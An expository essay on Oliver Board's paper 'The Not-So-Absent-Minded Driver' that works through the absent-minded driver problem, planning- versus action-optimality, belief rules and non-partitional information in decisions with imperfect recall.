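# Oliver Board's "The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver" and Decisions with Imperfect Recall

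## The driver who cannot tell the exits apart

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory about a man who may face the same choice twice and can never tell whether he has faced it before. It is the best-known example of a decision with imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something he once knew.

In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (2003), the economist Oliver Board reinterpreted action-optimality, a test from Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver*. A choice is action-optimal if it is best at the present intersection while behaviour at the other one stays fixed. Board then changed what the driver knows about his position. In the altered problems, he found a plan that is planning-optimal, meaning best as judged before the journey starts, but fails this test on the road. He also showed that a better-informed agent can end up with less than a worse-informed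 one. Oxford issued the paper in March 2003 as economics working paper number 147, before it appeared in *Research in Economics*, volume 57, pages 189–200.

The story comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, or remember whether he has already passed one, and he knows this while he is still in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find this implausible with two exits imagine the seventeenth instead. He cannot use any outside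 aid to memory, such as a mark on the dashboard. He ranks gambles by their average payoff.

An information set is the set of decision points an agent considers possible when he has to act. The driver has only one, and it contains both intersections. He knows he is at an intersection and can form a belief about which it is, but he cannot plan to act differently at the two, because any instruction he gives himself applies at both. In the standard theory, each decision point belongs to exactly one information set, but Board's variants drop that requirement.

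The driver is absentminded, which is the kind of imperfect recall in which a single path runs through the same information set more than once. Someone who forgets a password he picked also has imperfect recall, but he isn't absentminded, because he knows he is now being asked to repeat a password and not to pick one. To define perfect recall, Piccione and Rubinstein list, for each decision point, the information sets the agent has met and the actions he has taken. Recall is perfect if all the points in any one information set have the same list. The driver's two intersections are in the same information set, but his list is "an intersection" at the first and "an intersection, continued, an intersection" at the second.

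Piccione and Rubinstein also apply the problem to a driver who remembers every intersection vividly but cannot tell from his mental pictures which one he has reached. They take another interpretation from the mathematician J. R. Isbell, who in 1957 treated the decision maker as an organisation whose agents act at different times on the same simple instructions. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to AI agents being tested in simulations, where the test works only if the agent cannot tell whether it has been there before.

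### What to decide in the bar

Suppose first that the driver must settle on one action. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he passes both exits and gets 1. So he should continue, even though this means he will never get home.

Tossing a coin in the bar does not help the driver, since it only chooses between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1. He does better by tossing a coin at each intersection, which gives him a one in four chance of taking the second exit and a one in four chance of ending at the motel, for an average of 1.25. A rule like this is a behavioural strategy, which gives the probability of each action and has the agent draw afresh each time he acts. The driver can reach home because the two draws can come out differently, even though he does not know which one he is making.

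A fair coin is not quite the best device. Let p be the probability of continuing at an intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability p². His expected payoff is therefore

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the payoff peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3, and no plan the driver can make in the bar does better. A driver who follows this rule ends in the disastrous area on a third of his journeys, at home on two ninths and at the motel on the remaining four ninths.

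Randomising is worthwhile only because the driver is absentminded. Isbell proved that in a decision problem without absentmindedness, some plan with no random element always does at least as well as any behavioural strategy. In Piccione and Rubinstein's proof, this is because each probability enters the payoff only once along any path, so the payoff is a straight line in that probability and is highest at one end. The driver's p enters twice on the way to the motel, which produces the p² and puts the peak between the two ends. The power rises with more intersections. Tewolde and colleagues use a version with three, where the third exit is worth 10, driving past all of them is worth 1 and the earlier exits are worth nothing. The payoff is p³ + 10p²(1 − p). Always continuing yields 1, while continuing with probability 20/27 yields about 1.83.

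### Second thoughts at an intersection

So far, the driver has only chosen the best plan he can, given his bad memory. The puzzle arises when he reaches an intersection and reconsiders that plan.

The driver who cannot randomise has decided to continue, and he arrives at an intersection. Since his plan takes him through both intersections, he gives each a probability of one half. Exiting would get him 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, while continuing would get him 1, so exiting looks twice as good as the plan he made in the bar. But if he reflects that the same reasoning would have made him exit at the first intersection, he must conclude that he is there now and should continue after all. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this reasoning is circular.

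Letting him randomise removes neither the temptation nor the need to say what he should believe about his position. Write a for the probability he assigns to being at the first intersection, and suppose he can choose a new p, to apply here and at any intersection still to come. If he is at the first, the new rule is worth 4p − 3p², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, he gets 1 by continuing and 4 by exiting, which comes to 4 − 3p. He therefore maximises

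a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

The best choice is p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or zero where that is negative. This equals 2/3, the value the driver chose at the bar, only if a = 1, so his original plan remains optimal only if he is certain that he has not yet passed an exit.

The driver should not be certain which intersection he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein require consistent beliefs, which match how often he would reach each intersection over many journeys under his current plan. Over 300 journeys with p = 2/3, he reaches the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times. Three fifths of his arrivals are at the first, so a = 0.6. This belief depends on how he has driven up to now, so it stays fixed while he considers what to do next. With a = 0.6, the formula gives p = 1/3. By his estimate at the intersection, the new rule is worth 1.8 and the old plan 1.6, so he wants to exit twice as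 often as he had planned.

Some later retellings go further. In Milano and Perea's *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2023), the driver abandons the plan and leaves the highway for certain. Under Piccione and Rubinstein's formula, he would not. Exiting for certain is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than continuing for certain (worth 1) but only equal to keeping the old plan. He does better with p = 1/3 because he then still has some chance of getting home if he is at the first intersection.

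The driver would want to change the new rule too. If he had used p = 1/3 all along, three out of four of his arrivals at an intersection would be at the first one. With a = 3/4, the formula gives a continuation probability of 1/2, and a driver who had used 1/2 all along would want to change again. Under consistent beliefs a equals 1/(1 + p), so the formula implies that a driver who has been using p will want to use (4 − 3p)/6. This equals p only at p = 4/9. Exiting with probability 5/9 is thus the only rule that is time-consistent in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, meaning that it still looks best when the driver reconsiders it at an intersection and is free to reset his behaviour there and later. However, its expected payoff at the outset is only 32/27, or about 1.19, against 1.33 for the best plan.

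Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, mistakenly gives 5/9 in one place as the probability of continuing. Their original paper and another passage of the reply give it as the probability of exiting, which matches the algebra.

The slip occurs in a thought experiment in which the driver runs a computer program at each intersection to work out the rational strategy. After seeing the program's answer, he can type Y to act on it or N to replace the program with one that always continues with some stated probability. If the program prescribes the best plan from the bar, the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection, and the alternative on offer is 1/3, then by the calculation above he should type N. Yet it seems that a rational driver with a rational program should type Y whatever the alternative. Only a program that prescribes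 p = 4/9 never gives him a reason to replace it.

In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the agent wants to abandon his best plan even though it involves no randomising. He chooses L or R at two points he cannot tell apart, and then once more at a point he recognises as later. Choosing L every time gives a payoff of 1, the sequence L, R, R gives 3, and everything else gives 0. Even if he can randomise, his best plan is to choose L throughout. But at either of the first two points, he thinks he is equally likely to be at each, so switching to R from then on has an expected payoff of 1.5.

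### Another way to form beliefs

Everything after the pure-strategy case has relied on consistent beliefs, which come from counting arrivals at intersections. The driver still departs from his plan under Z-consistency, an alternative that Piccione and Rubinstein also find reasonable. Z-consistency starts from complete routes. Each route keeps the probability it had in the bar, and the driver divides that probability equally among the intersections along it at which he could now be. Under the plan with p = 2/3, the route that leaves at the first exit has probability 1/3 and contains only the first intersection. The other two routes have a combined probability of 2/3 and pass through both intersections, so each intersection gets half of that. The driver now puts the chance of being at the first intersection at 2/3 instead of 0.6. By Piccione and Rubinstein's formula, he should then continue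 with probability 5/12, well below the 2/3 he planned.

The alternative does not rescue the plan, and it has a defect of its own. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent will pass through one decision point (heads) or two (tails), and he cannot tell any of the three points apart. He always continues. Under Z-consistency, he believes at every arrival that the chance of heads is 1/2. Each time he arrives, someone offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses him $1 if it landed tails. Because he thinks the odds are even, he always accepts. On heads he wins $1.10 once, but on tails he takes the bet twice and loses $2, so he loses an average of 45 cents per run. An agent with consistent beliefs puts the chance of heads at 1/3 and turns the bet down. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves him worse off overall. How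 much it counts against Z-consistency is open to argument, since the pump works only because the bet is offered once per arrival, and consistent beliefs weight each outcome by its number of arrivals. Piccione and Rubinstein used consistent beliefs in their analysis but said they had no firm view about which definition was right.

Both rules are still in use. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues call consistency "generalized thirding" and Z-consistency "generalized double halving". The names come from rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a related puzzle about waking without knowing whether one has woken before.

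### Two principles in conflict

If the choice of beliefs does not cause the puzzle, something more basic must. Piccione and Rubinstein trace it to a conflict between two principles that both seem hard to deny. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it when the time comes to act, unless his information or preferences have changed. The driver wants the same things on the road as he did in the bar, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, so by this principle he should keep to his plan. The second is that a person should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs, and by this principle he should change his plan.

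With perfect recall, a strategy is optimal at the outset if and only if it is time-consistent. When people abandon their plans, as when someone resolves to save money and then spends it, economists usually attribute this to a change in tastes or information. But between planning and acting, the driver merely arrives at the place where he has to act.

Piccione and Rubinstein think committing to the best plan is the better guide in practice, calling it "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they cannot say where the reasoning at the intersection goes wrong, and they suggest that expected payoff may be the wrong thing to maximise there. In Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, the states a person is unsure about do not depend on what he does. Whether the driver is at the second intersection does depend on what he does, because he can get there only by continuing at the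 first, where he was following the same rule.

The recalculation also has a more practical weakness, which is that it assumes the driver can decide at the first intersection what he will do at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call that expectation naive for someone who knows he may reconsider when he gets there.

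## What the driver controls at an intersection

The driver has second thoughts because, at one intersection, he chooses a rule that will also apply at the next. Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that he can do this. They write, in a passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, that at one intersection he can determine "the action only there, and not at the other intersection". They add that any reasoning that holds at one intersection must also hold at the other, and that the driver knows this.

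Action-optimality combines these two premises. The driver takes as given what he does at the other intersection, whether it lies behind him or ahead, and looks for the best action at his current one. A rule is action-optimal if, assuming he follows it at the other intersection, he has no reason to depart from it at this one. Aumann and colleagues conclude that the driver weighs different considerations in the bar and on the road, but that this creates no paradox or inconsistency.

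### Choosing one action at a time

The driver continues with probability p at the present intersection and q at the other one. A driver with consistent beliefs assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first intersection and q/(1 + q) to being at the second.

If he is at the first intersection, he gets nothing unless he continues, and he then exits at the second with probability 1 − q. That is worth p(4 − 3q). If he is at the second, he gets 4 − 3p. Weighting the two by his beliefs gives

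[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = (4p + 4q − 6pq) / (1 + q).

The denominator does not contain p, so only the numerator affects his choice, and its slope in p is 4 − 6q. He should continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit for certain if q is above 2/3. In both cases, his best action here differs from what he assumes he does at the other intersection, which violates the second premise. At q = 2/3 the slope is zero, so every p is equally good, including 2/3. The only action-optimal rule is therefore the plan he made in the bar. The time-consistent rule is not action-optimal, because a driver who expects to continue with probability 4/9 at the other intersection should continue for certain at this one.

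Piccione and Rubinstein check the result directly. Under the best plan, the driver believes he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. Exiting gets him 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 8/5. Continuing at the first gets him an expected 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, because his "twin-self" at the second exits with probability 1/3. Continuing at the second gets him 1. The expected payoff from continuing is therefore 6/5 + 2/5, which is also 8/5.

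This tie depends on the beliefs being exactly 3/5 and 2/5. Under Z-consistency, the driver gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, and he would again want to change his plan. Even when the tie holds, it only removes his reason to deviate from the planned proportions and gives him no positive reason to randomise in them.

A driver who cannot randomise has no action-optimal rule, because he should exit at this intersection if he expects to continue at the other, and continue here if he expects to exit there. He still has a best plan, which is to continue. Aumann and colleagues did not find this case particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagree, and they have a point, because rational choice is choice from the options a person actually has, and those may not include randomising.

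### Why the best plan passes the test

Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test in their original article, where they credit discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. They call a strategy that passes "modified multiself consistent". Under the test, the agent holds consistent beliefs and assumes that he will follow the strategy on every other occasion. The strategy passes if, at each information set he has some chance of reaching, every action he might take under it is at least as good as any alternative.

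According to their Proposition 3, every planning-optimal strategy passes this test. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, likewise describe the agreement between the two stages as "a general phenomenon". Board later found a counterexample to this result by allowing information sets to overlap.

The driver's payoffs show why the proposition holds. The planning payoff is 4p − 3p², with slope 4 − 6p. At the first intersection, which he always reaches, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting, which is worth 0. At the second, which he reaches with probability p, continuing is worth 3 less than exiting, so the expected loss is 3p. Subtracting this loss from the gain at the first intersection gives 4 − 6p, the slope of the planning payoff.

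The same thing happens in any decision problem with ordinary information sets. When an agent slightly raises the probability of an action, he raises it at every point in the information set. To a first approximation, the effect on the planning payoff is the sum of the effects of raising it at each point alone, each weighted by the chance of reaching that point. Consistent beliefs use the same weights, divided by their total. So if another action looked better at the information set, moving a little probability towards it would improve the plan, and the plan could not have been the best. Z-consistent beliefs use different weights, which is why the tie broke above.

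The argument covers only small changes. Suppose the driver switches from 2/3 to 1/3 at only one intersection. Judged from the bar, his payoff falls from 4/3 to 2/3 if he switches at the first and rises to 2 if he switches at the second, so the two effects add up to zero. Yet if he switches at both, his payoff falls to 1. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, therefore treat the payoff from a one-off change as a first-order approximation, which can be badly wrong for large changes. They also note that no plan made in the bar could tell the driver to make a one-off change, because he would have to act differently at two intersections he cannot tell apart.

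### Rules that pass without being best

Because the test checks only one change at a time, a poor rule can pass it. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 2. A driver who always exits knows, on reaching an intersection, that it is the first. If he continued this once, he would exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Always exiting is therefore action-optimal, even though it yields 1 and always continuing yields 2.

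The example has a third action-optimal rule, continuing with probability p = 1/4, which is worse than the other two. The planning payoff, 1 − p + 2p², reaches its minimum of 0.875 there. The slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a driver following this rule finds exiting and continuing equally good and, by this test, has no reason to change, even though every other rule has a higher planning payoff.

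The driver faces a coordination problem here, because continuing benefits him only if he does it twice. The same failure can occur without absentmindedness. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. Two lefts yield a payoff of 1, two rights yield 2, and a mixture yields less than either. If he expects to go left on the other occasion, he should go left on this one. This remains true however large the reward for two rights, so an action-optimal rule can be worse than the best plan by any margin. Battigalli (1997) shows that without absentmindedness the test amounts to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given the others', of a game that assigns a separate player to every information set. Players in such a game can get stuck in an inferior equilibrium.

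Aumann and colleagues accept that their test allows this. They answer, as Piccione and Rubinstein report, that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage, before he sets out. On this view, the driver picks the best rule while still in the bar, and action-optimality shows only that he can carry it out without wanting to change his mind. Separating the two roles is sensible, but it means that the test cannot replace the plan.

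Computer scientists have a practical reason to settle for the weaker standard, because finding the best plan under imperfect recall is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. Tewolde and colleagues therefore search for action-optimal rules, which they call CDT equilibria, in their 2026 benchmarks. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished only on tiny problems, while methods that follow the slope of the payoff worked on much larger ones.

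*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) adds a second player, a policeman, to the driver's road. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond, and a camera covers the second exit. The driver gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise. If the players choose whole behavioural strategies, the game has no Nash equilibrium, because the driver always does at least as well with a rule that does not randomise, and the policeman can then predict where to wait.

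Lambert and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if each player controls only the present action. In this game, the driver continues with probability about 0.62, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. The driver escapes 38% of the time and cannot gain by changing the action at just one intersection. But against this policeman, 0.62 is the worst probability of continuing the driver could have chosen, and always exiting would let the driver escape 55% of the time.

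### Two agents in place of one driver

Itzhak Gilboa reaches the same answer as Aumann and colleagues by describing the problem differently. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), he argues that no information set should contain two decision points on the same path, and that the paradox comes from breaking this rule. He replaces the driver with two agents who both have the driver's payoff. Each is equally likely to act first, neither knows whether he is acting first or second, and each takes the other's behaviour as given.

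If one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q, their expected payoff is half of 4p − 3pq plus half of 4q − 3pq, or (4p + 4q − 6pq)/2. This is the driver's formula with a different divisor, so the only equilibrium in which both agents use the same rule is p = q = 2/3.

Gilboa's version also yields the driver's beliefs without a special rule for absentmindedness. The agent in the first role always acts, and the agent in the second acts only if the first continues. By ordinary updating, an agent who finds himself at an intersection assigns the first role a probability of 1/(1 + q), or 3/5 when q is 2/3. Bart Lipman, in *More Absentmindedness* (1997), observes that Gilboa makes essentially the same argument as Aumann and colleagues. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, compare Gilboa's approach to von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment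 of bridge as a game between two players, each a partnership.

But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Gilboa's two-agent game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues goes first and they get home, so the average payoff is 2, above the driver's maximum of 4/3. The driver cannot copy this because he cannot tell which of the two agents he is supposed to be. Gilboa's game therefore matches the driver's problem only if it also requires the same reasoning to hold at both intersections.

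### Is later conduct really fixed?

Piccione and Rubinstein do not dispute the calculations. They find the assumptions behind action-optimality plausible but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. They doubt that anyone would naturally think of the driver as Gilboa does, as two selves who each take the other as given. Aumann and colleagues complain that Piccione and Rubinstein never gave an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that no scenario could meet this demand if it had to start from assumptions that already guarantee consistent behaviour.

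Aumann and colleagues regard control over the action at a later intersection as a kind of wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein's best reply is to ask what equally mysterious process would convince a driver that his change of mind is a single event and "no evidence about future behavior", when he will soon face identical circumstances.

Aumann and colleagues are right that the driver at the first intersection cannot turn the wheel at the second, but he may still learn something from his choice now about his choice later. For Tewolde and colleagues, how he treats a change in his choice depends on which decision theory he uses. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, he treats the change as a one-off. Under evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action indicates, he assumes that he makes the same change every time he reaches an intersection.

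If the driver's choice is evidence about what he will do at the next intersection, it is also evidence about what he did at the previous one, where he faced the same circumstances. A change at both intersections, judged by its payoff from the start of the journey, is a new plan, and the best plan is still p = 2/3. The time-consistent rule, p = 4/9, requires a change that applies at the next intersection but not at the previous one, so taking the evidence into account does not lead to it. A driver who could commit himself to a new rule from now on could make such a change, but the similarity between the two occasions does not by itself let him do so.

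Battigalli takes a position in between. He lets an agent control his present action and his conduct at information sets that his original plan would never reach, arguing that the agent cannot send new orders to a later self who is already acting on the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object with a battlefield example. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Lambert and colleagues, who adopt the one-action view, call it one extreme and accept that it fits less well where people have more control over what they do later. How much the driver controls is a fact about his situation that the diagram of exits and payoffs does not show.

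### Board's reinterpretation

In his abstract, Board calls his account of action-optimality a "novel interpretation" but does not explain it. His short reference list offers a clue, since it includes Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). They ask what players must know about one another for their behaviour to form an equilibrium. In their account, a player takes a definite action and need not randomize. The probabilities in the equilibrium describe what the other players believe he will do.

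The citation suggests, but does not show, that Board similarly reads q as the driver's belief about his own conduct at the other intersection. On that reading, the driver should exit here if he is sure that he continues there, and continue here if he is sure that he exits there. Both actions are acceptable to him only if he gives continuing there a probability of 2/3. The equilibrium would then be in his beliefs about himself, and he would not need a randomising device.

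Board's other work makes this reading more plausible but doesn't confirm it. A chapter of his thesis, *Players' beliefs in extensive form games*, discusses models that treat a player's own choice as one of the facts about the world. These models can't represent what would happen if the player chose differently. The chapter adds a causal structure that can, and shows that the original models are sufficient without it under a condition of causal independence. Action-optimality relies on a similar independence when the driver varies p and holds q fixed.

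If this is Board's interpretation, it faces a difficulty that would not arise with two separate players. The driver knows that he reasons the same way at both intersections. If his reasoning always led to one action, he could work out what he does at the other intersection, and his belief q would have to be 0 or 1. A belief of 2/3 is reasonable only if something he cannot predict breaks the tie between exiting and continuing, and can break it differently each time.

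## When the driver sometimes knows where he is

So far, the driver has been equally unsure at both intersections. At the end of their original article, Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who would recognise the first intersection but, at the second, cannot tell which of the two he has reached. They suggest modelling him with non-partitional information but do not take the case further, saying that it needs new analytical frameworks. Board's variants of the driver problem use this kind of information.

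Ordinary information sets are partitional, meaning each decision point lies in exactly one. The partly confused driver knows where he is at the first intersection, but at the second he thinks he could be at either. The first intersection therefore lies in two information sets, which makes his information non-partitional.

The overlap means the driver is missing an inference. At the second intersection, he could reason that if he were at the first, he would know it, and since he doesn't know that he is at the first, he must be at the second. A driver who reasoned this way would always know where he was.

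*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, written in 1989) describes many ways in which people miss such inferences. Suppose that a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. Scientists who detected the rays would look for the cause and learn that the layer was decaying. If there were no rays, they might never think to look for them, and so would not learn that the layer was healthy. Geanakoplos contrasts Sherlock Holmes, who learned something from a dog that did nothing in the night, with Dr Watson, who takes signals at face value, as the partly confused driver does.

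### A best plan that fails on the road

Board found a planning-optimal strategy that is not action-optimal when information is non-partitional. Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 rules this out for ordinary information sets. The original payoffs can illustrate how this happens, though Board's own counterexample may be different.

The first exit is still worth 0, the second 4 and the end of the road 1. In the bar, the partly confused driver's best plan is to continue when he knows he is at the first intersection and leave when he is unsure. This gets him home every time, for a payoff of 4, compared with 4/3 for the original driver. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) find in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that a player's gain from perfect recall can be unlimited. Here perfect recall would not improve on this plan, because recognising the first exit is enough to get the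 driver home.

The problem arises at the second intersection. His plan takes him through both intersections on every journey, so consistency and Z-consistency both give each a probability of 1/2. Leaving is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2. Continuing is worth 4 at the first, because he expects to leave at the next one, and 1 at the second. Continuing therefore seems worth 2.5 on average, so he wants to abandon his plan, even though it was about to take him home.

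To find a rule that does pass the test, suppose he expects to continue with probability q the next time he is unsure. Leaving is still worth 2. Continuing is worth 4 − 3q at the first intersection and 1 at the second, which averages

(5 − 3q) / 2.

The two are equal at q = 1/3. If q is lower he should continue for certain, and if it is higher he should leave for certain, so the only action-optimal rule is to continue with probability 1/3 when unsure. At the first intersection, which he recognises, he has no reason to leave. He now gets home on two journeys out of three and ends up at the motel on the other, for an average payoff of 3.

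Letting him also reset his later behaviour does not restore the plan. At the second intersection, if he assigns probability 1/2 to each position, he should continue with probability 1/6 under Piccione and Rubinstein's formula. But at the first intersection, where he knows his position, he would want to leave with certainty at the next one. No rule satisfies him at both intersections, so this problem has no time-consistent rule.

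The more likely he thinks it is that he is at the first intersection, the more tempted he is to continue. If he gives this probability b and expects to leave at the next opportunity, continuing is worth 1 + 3b and leaving is worth 4 − 4b, so he keeps to the plan if b is at most 3/7. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver, from earlier work by Rubinstein, who would recognise the first intersection but at the second thinks there is a 10% chance that he is at the first. With these payoffs, he would value leaving at 3.6 and continuing at 1.3, so he would go home as planned.

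### Where the proof breaks

The probability of 1/2 comes from counting all visits to the intersections. Over 100 journeys under the best plan, the driver reaches each intersection 100 times. But he is unsure where he is on only 100 of those 200 visits, all of them at the second intersection. In the original problem, counting all visits gives the same result as counting only those on which he is unsure, because he is unsure at every intersection.

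Piccione and Rubinstein's proof of Proposition 3 matches two sums. The first adds up the effect of a small change in the plan over the points where the agent would carry it out. The second adds up his comparison on arrival over the points he considers possible. The proof depends on these being the same points, as they are when information is partitional.

For the partly confused driver they are not. Let p be the probability that he continues when unsure. If he continues at the first intersection, his planning payoff is 4 − 3p, which falls as p rises. The loss comes entirely from the second intersection, the only place where he follows this instruction. When he applies the test, however, he also counts a gain of 4 − 3q from continuing at the first, even though he would know where he was there and follow his other instruction. Weighting this gain and the loss of 3 equally gives an apparent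 advantage of (1 − 3q)/2 for continuing, which is positive whenever q is below 1/3.

### Knowing more and earning less

Board also showed that an agent with more information may do worse than an agent with less. Illustrating this requires a different pattern of overlap from the partly confused driver's, because even his action-optimal rule earns 3, well above the original driver's 4/3.

Suppose a driver is equally likely to be at exit 1, 2 or 3 and must decide once whether to leave the highway. Leaving gives a payoff of −2 at exit 1, 3 at exit 2 and −2 at exit 3, while staying always gives 0. If he has no idea which exit he is at, leaving gives −1/3 on average, so he stays and gets 0.

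A better-informed driver can always rule out at least one wrong exit, and he never rules out the right one:

| Actual exit | Exits he considers possible | What leaving seems worth | What leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −2 |

Leaving always looks better than staying, so he always leaves and loses 1/3 on average. He would have been better off knowing nothing.

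The cause is double counting. Exit 2, the only good one, is among the possibilities the driver considers at all three exits, while exits 1 and 3 are each considered at only one. The payoff of 3 therefore influences three decisions, although he can collect it only at exit 2. If his information were partitional, the exits would be divided into groups he couldn't tell apart, and each exit would count in exactly one decision. He could then do at least as well as an uninformed driver by making the uninformed choice in every group, and any improvement within a group would actually make him better off.

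Geanakoplos had already found the same effect in a bet with the same pattern of overlap. The bet has three possible states. The middle one has probability 3/7 and pays 1, and the other two have probability 2/7 each and lose 1. The better-informed agent always accepts and loses 1/7 on average, while an agent who could not tell the states apart would decline.

He also proved exactly when extra knowledge is safe. Whatever the payoffs and probabilities, an agent with non-partitional information does at least as well as one with coarser, partitional information if three conditions hold:

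- The agent always considers the true state possible.
- In any state he considers possible, he would know at least as much as he knows now.
- Any two of his information sets are either separate or one inside the other.

If any of these conditions fails, there is some decision in which knowing more makes the agent worse off. The driver at the three exits violates the last condition, because the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap but neither contains the other.

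Another of Geanakoplos's examples violates only the condition about what the agent would know in other states. Three states are equally likely, and a bet loses 2 in the first two and wins 3 in the third. In the first and third states, the agent considers all three states possible and declines. In the second, he rules out the first state, so the bet seems worth 0.5 and he accepts, losing 2. His average payoff is −2/3. An agent who knows nothing would always decline and get 0.

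The partly confused driver satisfies all three conditions, since his set at the first intersection lies inside his set at the second. Geanakoplos's theorem does not strictly cover him, because it treats the probability of each state as fixed, while the driver's chance of reaching the second intersection depends on whether he continues at the first. Still, his case shows that information can create a conflict between planning and acting without making the agent worse off than if he lacked it.

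The three exits can produce both of Board's results. A planner who understood how the driver's information varied from exit to exit would tell him to leave only when he is certain he is at exit 2. This plan earns 1 on average, the most anyone could get. But at exit 1 the driver thinks leaving is worth 0.5 and staying 0, so he wants to depart from the plan. He acts only once and has forgotten nothing, so overlapping information sets are enough to break Proposition 3 without absentmindedness.

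### Should he work out where he is?

An obvious objection is that a rational driver would draw the missing inference. Geanakoplos agrees that an agent who was aware of his errors would draw it, and that his information would then be partitional. Both of Board's results would disappear, because the partly confused driver would go home and earn 4, and the driver at the three exits would leave only at exit 2 and earn 1.

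The objection is particularly awkward for the partly confused driver because he needs to know his plan to work out his beliefs. Under the plan, he continues if he recognises the first intersection and leaves if he is unsure. If he notices that the plan now requires him to leave, he can conclude that he is at the second. Geanakoplos points out more generally that an agent who knew what his plan prescribed in every state could learn something from what it prescribes now. So the driver must remember enough of the plan to count his visits to each intersection, but fail to notice which part of it applies now.

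He would also be easy to exploit. Suppose that whenever he is unsure where he is, someone offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if he is at the first intersection and loses him $1 if he is at the second. He assigns a probability of 1/2 to each, so he accepts. But he is unsure only at the second intersection, so he loses $1 on every journey.

The reply is that the model is meant to describe people who reason imperfectly. Geanakoplos thinks that most economic actors are more like Watson than Holmes, but that their behaviour can still be purposeful and predictable. Partitional information implies negative introspection, the assumption that people know what they do not know. In *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology* (2002), Board notes that many consider this assumption inappropriate for knowledge. The partly confused driver lacks this ability. He does not know that he is at the first intersection,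 but he fails to notice his ignorance and use it.

The driver can infer with certainty that he is at the second intersection only if he is certain that he would have recognised the first. Similarly, someone who fails to find a proof of a theorem should not conclude that the theorem is false unless he is sure that he would have found a proof if there were one. In later work, Milano and Perea let the driver consider whether he is absentminded at only one of the exits or at both.

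But if he is unsure whether he would recognise the first intersection, the conflict disappears. Suppose he recognises it on a random half of his journeys and is otherwise unsure where he is. His information is then partitional, because he is unsure at the second intersection and at the first only when he fails to recognise it. His best plan is to continue when he recognises the first and to continue with probability 1/6 when unsure, for an average payoff of about 2.04. When unsure, he should assign probability 6/13 to being at the first intersection. Continuing and leaving then both have an expected payoff of 28/13, so the plan is action-optimal.

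The reply therefore defends the model as a description of fallible people, but it also makes the conflict less puzzling than the original one. The original driver seems to want to change his plan even though he has made no obvious mistake. The partly confused driver understands in the bar how his information will vary along the road, but no longer uses that understanding when he gets there. He made his plan with good reasoning and is now reasoning badly, so it is not surprising that the plan looks wrong to him. He should commit himself to the plan in advance if he can.

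### What the road reveals and what the driver remembers

An information set does not distinguish what a player was never told from what he has forgotten. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, argue that a description of a game's rules should not depend on who is playing. Information sets violate this principle because they depend partly on the player's memory. Battigalli and Generoso therefore model information and memory separately. The rules determine the messages each player receives as the game goes on. A "memory correspondence" then lists, for each sequence of messages and actions a player might experience, all the sequences consistent with what he remembers of it.

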